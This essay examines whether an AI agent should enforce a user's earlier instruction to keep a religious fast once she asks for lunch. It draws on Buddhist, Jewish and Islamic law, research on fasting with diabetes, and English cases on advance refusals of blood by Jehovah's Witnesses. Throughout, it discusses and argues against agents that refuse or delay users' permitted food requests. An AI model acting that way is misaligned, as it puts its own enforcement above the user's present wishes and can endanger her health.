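The Vinaya, the code of discipline for Buddhist monks and nuns, explicitly distinguishes wavering from leaving. A monk who has sex without first renouncing the training and declaring his weakness loses his place in the order for life. In the story behind that condition, some monks from the Vajji country broke their celibacy while still monks, then asked to rejoin the order after misfortunes struck them. The Buddha refused, but he ruled that a man who had renounced the training first could ordain again.

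A monk who sleeps with his wife before leaving monastic life can't come back, but doing so after he leaves doesn't bar his return. A Jewish vow, by contrast, can be annulled even after it has been broken.

The commentary within the Vinaya goes through possible statements one by one. A monk who says that he misses his mother, or "What if I were to renounce the Buddha?", has confessed weakness and remains a monk. If he says "I renounce the Buddha" or asks his listener to regard him as a layman, he has left, provided that certain conditions hold:

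- He is not insane, deranged or overwhelmed by pain.
- He means what he says, and is not joking or making a slip of the tongue.
- He says it to a human being of sound mind who understands him. Telling an animal or a god doesn't count.

The listener only has to understand. He doesn't have to agree, and the monk need not give a good reason.

The rule applies to ordained monks, and far more is at stake than a missed lunch, but its distinction is useful here. "I'm starving, maybe I should give up these fasts" resembles a confession of weakness, while "I've ended my fast" is a definite statement. The user's actual message, "Please order lunch", falls between them because it is definite about lunch but does not mention the fast.

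### Who could release the user

The exits compare as follows, leaving aside exemptions such as illness:

| Commitment | Who can end it early | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Jewish vow | A sage or three laymen | Hear the vow and the person's regret or opening, then recite a formula |
| Shabbat, Yom Kippur, Ramadan | Nobody | No procedure exists |
| Muslim voluntary fast | The person fasting | Stop; Hanafis, and Malikis without an excuse, then owe a day |
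| Muslim oath | The person who swore | Make the expiation |
| Catholic private vow | A parish priest or higher authority | Find a just cause |
| Perpetual vows in a Catholic order | The pope's officials or, in some orders, a bishop | Judge whether the causes are grave enough |
| Buddhist monk's training | The monk | Renounce it clearly, with a settled mind, to someone who understands |

Jewish, Catholic and Buddhist procedures usually involve another person and specific words. A Jewish panel or a Catholic priest also needs a reason to grant a release. The main exception is the Islamic rules on voluntary fasts and oaths, which let the person act alone.

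If a user chose a fast for herself, an agent that refuses every request to break it until nightfall is stricter than any of these traditions. A Jewish user might find three qualified men at 3 p.m. and be validly released from her vow ten minutes later. If the agent still refused her request for lunch, it would be enforcing a vow that no longer existed.

An agent that orders lunch at once makes a different mistake. The user may believe that her vow binds her until a panel releases her, and she may be so hungry that she forgets to ask for one. If she eats first, she breaks a vow she could have ended properly. The agent could ask in one line whether she wants to speak to someone, and answering would take her very little effort.

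The agent itself can't release the user from her vow. Having read the Talmud, it may know more about openings than her brothers do, but Jewish law gives the power to a sage or three laymen, and software is neither. A Catholic dispensation must come from someone who holds the required office or has been delegated the power by someone who does. The Vinaya requires a human listener. If an agent told a believer "Your vow is annulled" and she trusted it, she would eat while still under the vow.

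The agent could still help her reach the right person and work out what to say. If she then reports that her rabbi or priest has released her, it should normally believe her. Demanding a message from the rabbi would make him a key holder, which she may never have intended when she set up the fast.

A user who has stopped believing has no reason to use most of these procedures, because she would have to ask a panel for permission under a law she no longer accepts, or a priest to speak for a God she no longer believes in. Jewish law would still regard her as bound, and a rabbi may tell her so. But an agent that refused to order her lunch until she obtained a religious release would be requiring her to practise a religion she has left.

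## Illness and danger during a fast

If the user falls ill on the fast day, her request for lunch may fall under an exemption. She then keeps her religion's law by eating and needs no release. But the agent usually has only her word that she is ill.

### Who decides that a sick person must eat

Jewish law treats this problem in most detail for Yom Kippur, its strictest fast. It starts from a rule in the Mishnah, the oldest code of rabbinic law, and *Mishnayos Yoma Perek 8 Mishnah 5* gives that rule with a commentary. If a pregnant woman smells food and is overcome by a craving for it, she eats until she recovers. A sick person eats on the advice of medical experts, or on his own word if none are present, until he says "enough". On a plain reading, the patient's own opinion counts only when there is no expert to ask.

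The Talmud's discussion, translated in Hadran's *Yoma 83*, changes this rule so that when the patient and a doctor disagree, the one who favours eating prevails. Rabbi Yannai holds that if the patient says he needs food and the doctor disagrees, people should listen to the patient, because "the heart knows the bitterness of its soul" (Proverbs 14:10). If the doctor says he needs food and the patient refuses it, they should listen to the doctor, because illness may have confused the patient. To reconcile this with the Mishnah, the Talmud's editors argue that the Mishnah's text is incomplete and that the experts matter only when the patient says he can do without food.

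Mar bar Rav Ashi went further and held that a patient who says he needs to eat outweighs even a hundred doctors. Hadran's summary presents this as a real disagreement, since Rabbi Yannai would have followed several doctors against the patient. Later law took the more lenient view. *Section 618 Laws Relating to a Sick Person on Yom Kippur*, from the code of Shneur Zalman of Liadi, who founded the Chabad movement, works through the combinations:

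| What the patient says | What the doctors say | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I need to eat" | A hundred say he doesn't | He eats |
| "I don't need to eat" | One says he does | He eats |
| "I don't need to eat" | One says he does, one says he doesn't | He fasts |
| "I don't need to eat" | Two say he does, a hundred say he doesn't | He eats |
| "I don't need to eat" | One can't tell | He eats |
| "I don't know" | One says he doesn't | He fasts |

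In the third row the patient fasts because a doctor agrees with him, so nobody has reason to put his answer down to confusion.

A patient who eats only on doctors' advice gets portions smaller than a large date, with a pause between them about as long as it takes to eat four eggs, so that he never eats the quantity that carries the full penalty. If a patient knows that he needs food, the people caring for him don't limit his portions this way. They set the food in front of him, remind him that it is Yom Kippur, and let him decide how much to eat. They tell him to eat the full quantity if he thinks he may be in danger without it, and otherwise to eat less at a time.

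### Why saving a life overrides the Sabbath

These rulings rest on the principle that saving a life overrides almost every other commandment, including the Sabbath. In Hadran's *Yoma 85*, several rabbis out walking are asked where this principle comes from. Rabbi Yishmael argues from the law that lets a householder kill a burglar who may be ready to kill him. Rabbi Shimon ben Menasya reasons that breaking one Sabbath to save a man lets him keep many more. Shmuel, a later sage, quotes the instruction in Leviticus to live by the commandments and adds that people should not die by them.

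Rava found a flaw in every argument except Shmuel's. The others show at most that people may break the Sabbath when the danger is certain, while Shmuel's verse also covers danger that is only possible. In most real emergencies, the danger is uncertain. In the Mishnah's example, a building has collapsed, and rescuers dig on the Sabbath even if they don't know whether anyone is under the rubble or still alive. They keep digging even for someone who will live only a short while longer.

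Treatment also may not wait until the Sabbath ends. A Talmudic passage on Sefaria rejects such a delay even when the danger is uncertain, and Maimonides ruled the same way, according to Hidabroot, an Orthodox Jewish site. In *Torat HaAdam, The Gate of Malady, The Matter of Danger*, also on Sefaria, Nachmanides advises against deliberately assigning the work to people of lower religious standing, who might hesitate if they thought observant men were unwilling to do it themselves. An AI agent that answered "I can make an exception if you really need one" would encourage similar hesitation in the patient.

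An exemption covers only what is necessary. A user with chest pains on Saturday may call an ambulance, and her agent should help her do it at once instead of holding the message until nightfall. She still may not read a work email about the budget.

### Illness and travel in Ramadan

The Qur'an sets out the duty to fast in Ramadan and the exemptions together. Verses 2:184–185 let anyone who is ill or travelling fast the same number of days later, provide for feeding a poor person as a substitute, and explain that God wants ease for people, not hardship. *Telemonitoring in fasting individuals with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus during Ramadan* also lists pregnancy and general weakness that could lead to complications as grounds for exemption. People with a long-term illness may never be able to make up the days. Their usual substitute is *fidya*, which *Improving knowledge on the management of diabetes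 mellitus during Ramadan* describes as meals or money for the poor for each missed day.

These exemptions are broader than the one for Yom Kippur, which requires at least a possible danger to life. A Muslim traveller is allowed to eat even in perfect health. If the user told her agent to order no food in daylight while she was at home, and then asks for lunch from a hotel 500 kilometres away, she may be exempt because she is travelling. The agent could easily miss this, because she would make the same request if she were simply hungry. But it can see her location, and she has to make up the day later, so offering to note the missed day would help her more than a warning.

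### Fasting with diabetes

Researchers have studied religious fasting more closely in diabetes than in any other illness. More than 150 million Muslims have diabetes, according to the International Diabetes Federation's notice *14th DaR Conference presents updated Ramadan Guidelines and Risk Calculator* (2025). Insulin and some diabetes tablets keep lowering blood sugar when the patient has not eaten, and very low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia) can cause confusion, fainting and seizures.

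The classic evidence comes from the EPIDIAR study, reported in *A population-based study of diabetes and its characteristics* (2004). Investigators in 13 countries recruited 12,914 people with diabetes, asked them about the Ramadan of 2001 after it had ended, and analysed data from 12,243. Of those with type 2 diabetes, the common form, 78.7% had fasted for at least 15 days, as had 42.8% of those with type 1, who depend on insulin. During Ramadan, severe hypoglycaemia rose from about 4 to 30 episodes a month per 1,000 people with type 2, and from about 30 to 140 per 1,000 people with type 1.

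Those figures are 25 years old, and the excess may now be smaller. *Fasting safely during Ramadan with diabetes*, a set of recommendations from the Arab Diabetes Forum, credits better education, newer drugs and improved glucose monitoring. EPIDIAR also could not separate the effect of fasting from the effects of other changes patients made alongside it. Severe episodes were more common in people who had changed their doses or physical activity.

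Doctors now sort patients with a points system that the International Diabetes Federation developed with the Diabetes and Ramadan alliance (IDF-DAR). Afandi, Suliman and colleagues, in *The 2026 Update of the IDF-DAR Risk Calculator for Fasting*, pair each score with religious guidance:

| Score | Medical view | Religious guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 (low) | Fasting is generally safe, with monitoring | Fasting is obligatory |
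| 3.5–6 (moderate) | Safety is uncertain | Fasting is preferred, but concerns about health can excuse the patient |
| Over 6 (high) | Fasting is unsafe | The patient is exempt |

Pregnancy adds 6.5 points, enough by itself to make a woman high-risk. Having had no teaching about fasting adds 1 point. Using a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn on the body, takes off half a point because it warns the patient in time to act. The new version also includes automated insulin delivery, in which a pump adjusts the dose from the sensor's readings. Half a point changes the category only for someone near a boundary. The committee set these weights by reviewing studies and reaching a consensus, so the half point doesn't measure how many emergencies a monitor prevents.

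The calculator's record is mixed. Afandi and colleagues describe an earlier test in which 312 specialists scored 26 written cases with the 2021 version, and their accuracy ranged from 33% to 85%. In Bangladesh, 71% of patients fasted despite a high-risk classification, and few had complications. *Ramadhan fasting for people living with chronic illness* notes that no controlled trials had tested the system. If specialists with a full case history disagree this much, an agent that mostly manages a calendar should not score its user's risk.

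Once the fast has begun, blood glucose readings matter more than the risk score. FODHub's online calculator, *Ramadan Fasting Risk (IDF-DAR)*, advises patients to break the fast if their blood glucose falls below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) or rises above 300 (16.6 mmol/L), and adds that testing does not invalidate the fast. *Knowledge, attitudes, and practices of community pharmacists regarding the management of diabetes*, a survey of 301 Saudi pharmacists, counted slightly different thresholds as correct: below 60 at any time, 70 or lower in the morning, or above 300. A reading of 65 at 3 p.m. would therefore be a reason to break the fast under the calculator's thresholds but not under the survey's. A user with diabetes should give her agent the glucose thresholds set by her own doctor before the fast starts.

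Many patients don't stop even when they reach these levels. *Can Mini-Dose Glucagon Prevent Fasting-Induced Hypoglycemia and Preserve Fasting?* cites a study in which 75% of participants avoided breaking their fast close to sunset even while they had hypoglycaemia. *Safety of high-risk diabetic patients during Ramadan at a tertiary care hospital* followed 130 high-risk patients in Pakistan whose doctors had advised them not to fast. Fifty-two fasted anyway, and 28 of them had hypoglycaemia. For an agent's users with diabetes, failing to ask for food when ill is more dangerous than inventing an illness to get it.

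### When the earlier instruction is the unhealthy one

When a user has an eating disorder, the original instruction to enforce a fast can be the problem, rather than the later request to break it. People with anorexia nervosa restrict food, usually out of an intense fear of gaining weight, and may become dangerously malnourished. A religious fast gives them a reason for not eating that family and friends are unlikely to question. If such a user tells her agent on Thursday to order nothing on Friday and to ignore her if she begs, the instruction may come from her illness, and asking for lunch may be the healthiest thing she does on Friday. An agent that refused would then be helping the illness keep her from eating.

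An agent can't diagnose an eating disorder, and most people who fast don't have one. Questioning every Muslim about her weight during Ramadan would be insulting and useless. But some signs should make the agent cautious. The user may add fast days that aren't in her religion's calendar, lengthen each fast, or mention calories and weight when she writes about God. She may ask the agent to hide skipped meals from her husband. These signs don't prove she has an eating disorder, since some devout people fast often and prefer to do it privately. They are still good reasons for the agent to decline to block food orders, tell her it is worried, and suggest a doctor. If she later asks for lunch, the agent should order it without mentioning the fast.

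Scrupulosity is harder to see from outside. Clinicians use the word for a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder in which a person fears sin so much that she can't accept ordinary religious permission. She may feel bound to fast on Yom Kippur even after her doctor and her rabbi have both told her to eat. In *Section 618 Laws Relating to a Sick Person on Yom Kippur*, God's warning in Genesis, "I will demand the blood of your souls", applies to a patient who knows that he must eat but refuses out of strictness, and those around him should feed him against his will.

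An agent should not force-feed anyone, and that ruling assumes there are people at the bedside who can see the patient. The agent can, however, stop enforcing the fast. If the user says that her doctor has forbidden the fast and asks for help keeping it anyway, she is no longer asking for help following her religion, because it no longer requires her to fast.

An agent should also be careful with reassurance. A scrupulous user may ask whether she is allowed to eat, accept the answer, and ask again ten minutes later. Therapists who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder generally discourage repeated reassurance, because the relief is brief and the need for it grows. An agent can do more harm here than an impatient brother, because he would eventually stop answering and it would not. It would do better to remind her once of what her rabbi decided, and then encourage her to eat and to talk to her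 therapist, if she has one.

Not every patient who fasts against advice is scrupulous. Some of the 52 patients in Pakistan may have understood the risk and accepted it to observe Ramadan. One difference is whether the person can believe that they are allowed not to fast, and an AI agent may not be able to tell this from a few typed messages.

### "I feel faint"

Suppose the user writes at 3 p.m. on Friday, "I feel faint. Please order lunch." She may be hungry, dehydrated, or diabetic with a blood glucose of 50 mg/dL, and the agent can't tell which.

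The agent can compare the two mistakes it might make. If it orders lunch for a woman who was only hungry, she has broken a fast, which she may be able to make up. If it refuses a woman whose blood sugar is falling, she may lose consciousness alone in her kitchen. Suppose, for illustration, that the second mistake is 1,000 times as bad as the first. Refusing is then better only if the chance of real danger is below 1 in 1,001. A believer might consider a broken fast 20 times worse than that, which raises the threshold to about 1 in 50. For a healthy adult, the true chance could be below 1 in 50, so the answer depends on how bad the believer considers each mistake. But Jewish law already settles this comparison for its believers, because even a possible danger to life overrides the Yom Kippur fast.

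An agent's refusal to order food is less dangerous if the person fasting can still walk to the fridge, which is a reason for the agent never to control every source of food. But the food in the fridge is a poor reason for the agent to refuse, because someone who is faint may be unable to get up.

A lunch delivery may also take 40 minutes, and a person with low blood sugar needs something sugary within a few. The agent should place the order, but also tell her to sit down and eat or drink whatever is nearest. It should ask whether she takes insulin or other diabetes medicine and whether anyone is with her, without delaying the food to wait for her answers. If she reports chest pain, or her messages stop making sense, it should direct her to the emergency services. If the agent mentions the fast, it can follow the practice at the Yom Kippur bedside, where the patient already has food in front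 of them when the reminder is given.

An agent that demanded a doctor's note or a glucose reading before helping a user break her fast would be stricter than the religious rule. Mar bar Rav Ashi held that a patient who says she needs to eat should be fed even if a hundred doctors disagree. If the user has linked a glucose monitor to the agent, it can use the readings as the Talmud uses a doctor's opinion, to support eating but not to forbid it. A reading of 55 is a reason to urge her to eat even if she insists that she feels fine. If she says she feels unwell, the agent shouldn't refuse her because the reading is 100, since dehydration and many other problems leave blood sugar normal.

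Under this policy, a user can get around the fast by falsely claiming to be faint, so the constraint seems to bind only honest people. Shneur Zalman's code addresses the same worry with a presumption. When a sick person knows that it is Yom Kippur and still asks for food, the people around him assume that he feels a need for it, not that he is wicked. This is partly charity and partly a sensible inference, because someone who cares about the day rarely asks to eat on it for no reason.

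The inference is weaker for the agent's user. The code covers a person already known to be sick, and her fast may matter less to her than Yom Kippur does to that person. If she reports feeling faint every Friday at noon, the agent should still order the lunch, then raise the pattern on Monday, when she has eaten. Either fasting doesn't suit her health or she no longer wants the rule.

A false claim also gains her very little. She could have bought the sandwich herself, and if she believes that she owes the fast to God, deceiving a piece of software doesn't release her from it. The more serious risk comes from an agent that refuses hungry users and helps faint ones. Its users would soon learn to say they feel faint, much as Abaye feared that people would claim a regret they did not feel. After a few months, the agent could infer almost nothing from "I feel faint", even when it was true.

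## Advance refusals of blood by Jehovah's Witnesses

Dworkin imagined a Jehovah's Witness who signs a refusal of blood and later pleads for it, and English judges have since decided similar cases. These cases are the closest legal precedent for the user's situation, because a believer refuses something in advance on religious grounds and later says or does something that contradicts the refusal. Jehovah's Witnesses are a Christian denomination of more than nine million people. They base their refusal of transfusions on the biblical command to "abstain from blood", according to MyJoyOnline's *Each Jehovah's Witness member now decides whether to accept or donate*.

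### The rules in the Mental Capacity Act

In English law, an advance decision is a refusal of medical treatment that an adult makes while she has capacity and that applies if she later loses it. *Re PW* (Poole, 2021) sets out in full the rules in sections 24 to 26 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005. A person lacks capacity if a problem with her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a decision. Courts presume that adults have capacity, and an unwise choice doesn't show that someone lacks it.

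For most treatments, a spoken refusal is enough. To refuse treatment that would keep her alive, she must do so in writing, sign it in front of a witness who also signs, and state that it applies even if her life is at risk. Doctors must then follow the refusal as if she were making it at that moment, even if they think the treatment would be best for her. But an advance decision fails in any of these cases:

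- She still has capacity, so doctors must ask her.
- She withdrew it while she had capacity. She can do this orally, even if the refusal was in writing.
- She later signed a lasting power of attorney, a document appointing people to decide for her, that covers the same treatment.
- She has done anything else "clearly inconsistent" with its remaining her fixed decision.
- The treatment or circumstances are not the ones she specified, or she did not foresee something that would have affected her decision.

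Poole writes that a person with capacity "is not at all bound by their advance decision". A Witness who signs a refusal of blood and later asks for blood while he has capacity can have it, as Dworkin thought he should. An advance decision therefore acts as a Ulysses contract only while the person lacks capacity.

### A change of faith: HE v A Hospital NHS Trust

The leading case on change of belief predates the Act. In *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), Mr Justice Munby had to decide urgently whether doctors could give blood to a young woman known as AE. 39 Essex Chambers' *Advance Decisions*, a barristers' guide, explains that while AE was a Jehovah's Witness, she signed a printed form refusing blood in absolute and irrevocable terms. She had since rejected that faith and converted to Islam.

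Munby held that her conversion had revoked the refusal, because the form depended on an assumption that was no longer true. Even if he was wrong, there was considerable doubt about whether the refusal still stood, and he resolved the doubt in favour of keeping her alive. Without a valid refusal, the transfusion was clearly in her best interests.

He also held that nobody can make an advance refusal irrevocable. An advance refusal expresses the patient's right to decide for herself, so an irrevocable one is "a contradiction in terms". He compared signing one to selling oneself into slavery. The same rule voids any limit a patient places on her own power to revoke, such as a clause requiring her to do so in writing. Once a patient can neither decide nor express her wishes, her refusal becomes irrevocable in practice, but only because nobody else can revoke it.

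Munby required whoever relied on the refusal to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it was still valid and applied to the situation. Someone who claimed that an undisputed refusal had lapsed had to point to some reason for thinking so, such as the patient's words, conduct or loss of faith.

AE's case resembles that of a user who sets a weekly Sabbath rule, leaves her religion and forgets to delete the rule. If she asks for her email one Saturday and mentions that she has converted, an agent following *HE* would not ask her to cancel the rule separately. But conversion is unusually clear evidence that someone has left a religion, and most people who lose their faith don't join another.

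In a footnote, Munby raised the harder problem of a "twilight" patient who can no longer make the decision but can still say what she wants. He did not need to resolve it to decide AE's case.

### A change of answer: Re PW

Mrs W was one such patient, an 80-year-old with Alzheimer's disease who had been a Jehovah's Witness for most of her adult life. In September 2021 she went into hospital vomiting blood from a stomach tumour. Her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, fell to 5.0 grams per decilitre (12 to 15 is normal). Another bleed would almost certainly kill her without treatment, but with blood and further treatment she might live another five to ten years.

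A junior doctor then found a refusal the patient had signed in November 2001. In it, she rejected other people's blood and her own stored blood "under any and all circumstances", and stated that the refusal would remain in force until she revoked it in writing. Her four children had never heard of the document. They were hostile to her religion and believed she had joined it to please her late husband.

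At 3 p.m. on 17 September, a consultant geriatrician asked Mrs W whether she would accept blood if it would save her life. She said she would, "if it was clean blood", meaning blood free from diseases. When he came back thirty minutes later, she said she wouldn't have a transfusion. He told her she would die without it, and she replied, "In that case, I'll die." She added that she had made her peace with Jehovah.

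Poole heard the case by telephone from 11.45 that night until 3.25 the next morning, while doctors stood by with the blood. He found that Mrs W lacked capacity, because she could not retain or weigh what the doctors told her. He then had to decide whether she had done anything clearly inconsistent with the refusal remaining her fixed decision.

He read the test closely. "Done" includes words as well as actions, and covers things a person does after losing capacity, although she can formally withdraw a refusal only while she still has it. "Clearly" means that a court should not strain to find an inconsistency. "Fixed" means that wavering may be enough. Unlike Munby, he put the burden of proof on the hospital, which was challenging the refusal. He relied on three events:

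- In August 2020 Mrs W gave her children power of attorney over her health and welfare, except for life-sustaining treatment. She did not tell them to refuse blood, although the 2001 form also covered transfusions that were not needed to save her life.
- When she signed it, she told them she would want to be resuscitated. In 2021 she had a mistaken "do not resuscitate" notice removed from her records, again without mentioning blood.
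- She accepted a transfusion at 3 p.m. on 17 September.

The Official Solicitor, who represented Mrs W, argued that this was not clear enough, since she had kept attending Witness meetings until very recently. Poole acknowledged that the evidence was mixed, but he held that the 2001 refusal was no longer valid and authorised the transfusion because it was in her best interests.

### How convincing the judgment is

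The first two events are weaker evidence than Poole suggests. Mrs W chose not to let her children decide about life-sustaining treatment, which might mean she considered that question settled. Wanting to be resuscitated is also consistent with refusing blood, since Witnesses generally accept other medical care and her form asked for treatment without blood.

Mrs W had also refused blood when speaking to the surgeon and to another geriatrician, so the judgment records three refusals and one acceptance. Poole gave the acceptance more weight because the geriatrician thought that she had been reasoning at 3 p.m. and reciting stock phrases half an hour later. But religious people often express sincere beliefs in stock phrases. After the second conversation, the geriatrician had written that, on balance, she had capacity to refuse, but he changed his mind before the hearing. If the court had accepted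 his original opinion, her second answer would have settled the case and she would probably have died.

Poole's best argument is that he didn't have to choose between her two answers, because even if they deserved equal weight, someone who gives both within an hour hardly has a "fixed" decision. This is a fair reading of "fixed", but it makes advance refusals easy to defeat when people have dementia, since the disease may cause them to contradict themselves. Dworkin would have upheld the earlier refusal of a Witness who was no longer competent, whereas in *Re PW* the words of such a person helped to defeat her own refusal.

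Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Advance decisions, Jehovah's Witnesses*, a commentary on the case, largely defends the judge. It says some readers may look for discrimination against a Witness's beliefs in the judgment, but calls that unfair. It concludes that advance decisions may be more "brittle" than people realise, and recommends that anyone making one include a statement of their values. A judge who sets the refusal aside can still use the statement to work out what the person would have wanted.

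A user could do something similar on Thursday by adding a sentence to her instruction: "I fast because I promised God, and if I ask for lunch I'll probably just be hungry." The agent could then remind her of her reasons, and ask about them specifically if they seemed to have changed.

### Pressure from relatives and beliefs that allow no weighing

A refusal can also fail because it was not the patient's own decision. In *Re T* (1992), a pregnant woman was in a car accident. The woman was not a Jehovah's Witness, but her mother was. After spending time alone with her mother, she told hospital staff that she did not want blood and signed a refusal form. She later became critically ill and could no longer decide for herself. The Court of Appeal allowed a transfusion, partly because her mother's influence had undermined her ability to choose freely.

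Under the judges' test, relatives may argue as hard as they like, provided the patient still makes up her own mind and isn't just agreeing for the sake of peace. The same test applies to a user whose husband stood beside her while she set up the fast. It also applies when she later asks to break the fast, perhaps because colleagues are teasing her at a restaurant. An agent that asks about pressure only when she sets the rule would miss the teasing.

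An advance refusal can also be challenged on the ground that religious belief itself prevents the patient from weighing the options. The court considered this argument in *Nottinghamshire Healthcare NHS Trust v RC* (2014), which concerned a Jehovah's Witness in prison. 39 Essex Chambers' *Nottinghamshire Healthcare NHS Trust v J* describes an earlier hearing, apparently about the same man. He was 23, and his personality disorder led him to injure himself so badly that he bled profusely. He had signed an advance refusal of blood.

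A doctor reported "relatively little 'weighing'" in the prisoner's decision because his faith absolutely prohibited blood, according to a passage quoted on the legal blog suesspiciousminds that appears to come from the later judgment. The judge, Mr Justice Mostyn, urged great caution in applying the test to religious beliefs. Drawing on John Stuart Mill, he said that a Muslim could not "weigh" the merits of eating pork because it was out of the question. He found that the prisoner had capacity, so the refusal stood.

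This seems right, since otherwise the most committed believers would be the easiest to overrule. A user who won't consider eating on a fast day, however hungry she is, can still decide for herself. The same is true if she asks for lunch without giving a reason, because the law also protects irrational or unexplained choices.

In February 2026, the High Court in Ireland reached a different decision about a younger patient. The Irish Times' *Pregnant girl (16) can be given treatment despite religious objection* (2026) reports that a 16-year-old with Witness parents refused blood. Her doctor thought religion had clouded her judgement so much that she couldn't truly weigh the information. The judge authorised any transfusion she might need. She was a minor, so the ruling doesn't undermine *RC*. She had also told her court-appointed guardian that it would be easier if someone else decided, although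 she would still feel guilty. Some users may likewise want an agent to make a religious decision for them, whichever way it goes.

### Rulings and changes of doctrine in 2025 and 2026

Recent English cases have left the basic rules in place. In *Re AB*, a June 2025 case that did not involve religion, Poole (2025) considered a "living will" that a 43-year-old man had apparently signed about a month before a cardiac arrest damaged his brain. His fiancée said the document was genuine, while his family suspected forgery or pressure. Doctors did not see it until almost four months after his injury, and more than a year passed before the court ruled on its meaning. Poole wrote that courts should try to work out what the person had decided, rather than read such a document like a statute or a commercial contract. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026), the refusal eventually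 took effect and his treatment stopped.

An agent could read Thursday's ban on food orders in the same way when the lunch is for the neighbour's child.

In June 2026, the court in *Cumbria, Northumberland, Tyne and Wear NHS Foundation Trust & Anor v QF* (Theis, 2026) authorised a transfusion for a detained psychiatric patient who objected to it. She lacked capacity, and her objection was not based on religion or on an advance refusal. The case shows that a present objection can be overridden when someone can't decide for herself, but it has little bearing on a competent user who asks an AI agent for lunch despite an earlier religious rule.

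The Witnesses' own rules have changed more than the law has. In March 2026 their Governing Body began letting members decide whether to store their own blood for later use (Los Angeles Times, *Jehovah's Witnesses ease policy on transfusions*, 2026). On 18 September it also let them decide whether to accept the four main components of other people's blood: red cells, white cells, platelets and plasma. The ban on whole blood remains (Smith, *Jehovah's Witnesses allow blood-derived products but keep ban on whole-blood transfusions*, 2026). Bioethics Today's *The End of an Absolute* (2026) calls the change one of the most consequential to the religion's medical doctrine in modern times, but warns against overstating it.

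In her 2001 form, Mrs W refused both her own stored blood and all four components. If a Witness who had signed the same form arrived at a hospital unconscious today, doctors would have to ask whether she still meant it. Under the Act, a refusal doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that she failed to foresee something that would have affected her decision. If she refused red cells only because her religion forbade them, the new rule probably would have affected her decision. But she might still refuse them on grounds of conscience. The form also cited the hazards of transfusion, a medical reason that doesn't depend on doctrine. It is unclear how English courts will treat these older forms.

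A user's religion could also change its rules after she has instructed her agent. If her church abolished the Friday fast, an agent that kept enforcing it would be stricter than the church. But the agent shouldn't assume she wants to stop, because she might value the fast for its own sake. It could tell her about the change before the next fast and ask whether she wants to keep fasting.

### What applies to an agent

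Under the model of the Mental Capacity Act, a hungry user's present request overrides Thursday's instruction because she still has capacity. This holds whether she is having a lapse or has lost her faith. The test of whether a decision is "fixed" applies to people who can no longer decide. An agent does not need to search a competent user's history for signs that her commitment has weakened, because it can ask her. If she asks for lunch at 3 p.m. and tells the agent at 3.30 to cancel it, the agent should cancel it if it still can.

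The model becomes dangerous if an agent applies it mechanically to someone who really has lost capacity. Suppose a diabetic user's blood sugar falls so low that she is confused. The agent should get her sugar and help. Under the Act, however, even temporary incapacity is enough for an advance refusal to take effect, so the agent could wrongly treat Thursday's instruction as binding just when she most needed food. The Act covers refusals of treatment from people providing health care, and a message about food orders is not one. Even as a medical refusal, the message would lack the signature, the witness and the statement that it applies if her life is at risk.

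Much less is usually at stake in a fast than in a refusal of blood, which partly weakens the case for the later request. Munby resolved doubts against the refusal because the patient might die. Missing lunch seldom harms a healthy adult, so an agent has less reason to abandon the fast whenever it is in doubt, and it can take a moment to ask the user what she wants.

The consequences are also easier to repair when the request is to break a fast. Nobody can undo a death or a transfusion, but a user who eats can often fast on another day, and one who waits ten minutes while the agent checks that she is sure can still have lunch. For a believer, however, breaking a vow may be a serious wrong even if she can make up the day.

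Bodily intrusion may be the most important difference. A doctor who ignores a refusal of blood puts something into a patient's body against her stated will, which is why the law gives such refusals so much force. An agent that ignores Thursday's instruction only orders a meal, which the user can still decide not to eat. The agent therefore has less reason to obey that instruction than a doctor has to obey a refusal of blood, even before the user changes her mind.

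The law also distinguishes refusals from demands, since an advance decision can forbid a treatment but can't oblige doctors to provide one. "Don't order food for me" resembles a refusal, while "cancel any meal I order myself" is a demand that the agent act against her later. The Act offers no precedent for making that kind of demand binding, though some psychiatric directives go further.

Munby's rule against irrevocable refusals would be too strict if agents copied it exactly. It voids any restriction a patient places on her own power to revoke, presumably even a five-minute delay she chose herself. But people often validly restrict themselves in smaller matters, for instance by signing a one-year lease. His reasoning concerned life and bodily freedom, and a short delay before lunch threatens neither for a healthy adult. A clause requiring the agent to ignore her until nightfall, whatever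 she says, is much closer to what he rejected.

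## Laws on binding one's later self

English law lets patients refuse treatment in advance, but not irrevocably, and it doesn't let them demand treatment in advance. Some other legal systems let psychiatric patients arrange to be treated even if they later object. These laws impose strict conditions and deal with severe illness, not with healthy adults who want to break a religious rule they set for themselves earlier.

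### Vermont's Ulysses clause

People with bipolar disorder can move between sound judgement and severe mania, and during an episode they may refuse treatment they would have accepted a month earlier. A self-binding directive, the psychiatric form of a Ulysses contract, lets them consent in advance, while they are well, to admission, medication and ways of calming a crisis before it gets worse. The Netherlands has explicit legal provisions for such directives, according to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*. Germany makes ordinary advance directives binding in mental health care but has no explicit provisions for self-binding ones.

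The American state of Vermont starts from a strong rule against treating people over their objections, even when they lack capacity. One exception covers an incapable patient who would otherwise die or suffer serious, irreversible injury because care could not begin within 24 hours. Another is what the Vermont Department of Mental Health's *Advance Directives for Healthcare Q&A* calls a "Ulysses Clause". In it, the patient names a representative who may authorise or refuse care over her objection once she lacks capacity. (The statute calls this person her "agent", but means a human being.) Vermont Statutes Online's *Authority and obligations of health care providers* gives the conditions:

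- The representative accepts the responsibility in writing.
- The patient's clinician signs to confirm that she appeared to understand the benefits, risks and alternatives.
- A lawyer, an ombudsman, a mental health patient representative or someone designated by the probate court explains the clause to her. This person signs to confirm that she appeared to understand it and to be free from duress and undue influence. If she is in hospital at the time, the explainer must be independent of the hospital.
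- The clause specifies the treatments and states that she wants them, or doesn't want them, even if she objects when the time comes.
- She acknowledges that she is giving up her right to refuse or receive treatment while she lacks capacity, and that a clinician will judge whether she does.

The clinician and the explainer must each meet her in person the first time she signs a clause, but they can meet her by video for later versions.

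The clause takes effect only when two clinicians find that she lacks capacity. Until then, her own decision overrides her representative's, and the department compares the two to a pilot and co-pilot. Once the clause is in effect, the representative still has to authorise the treatment and can decide, after seeing the patient, not to use the power.

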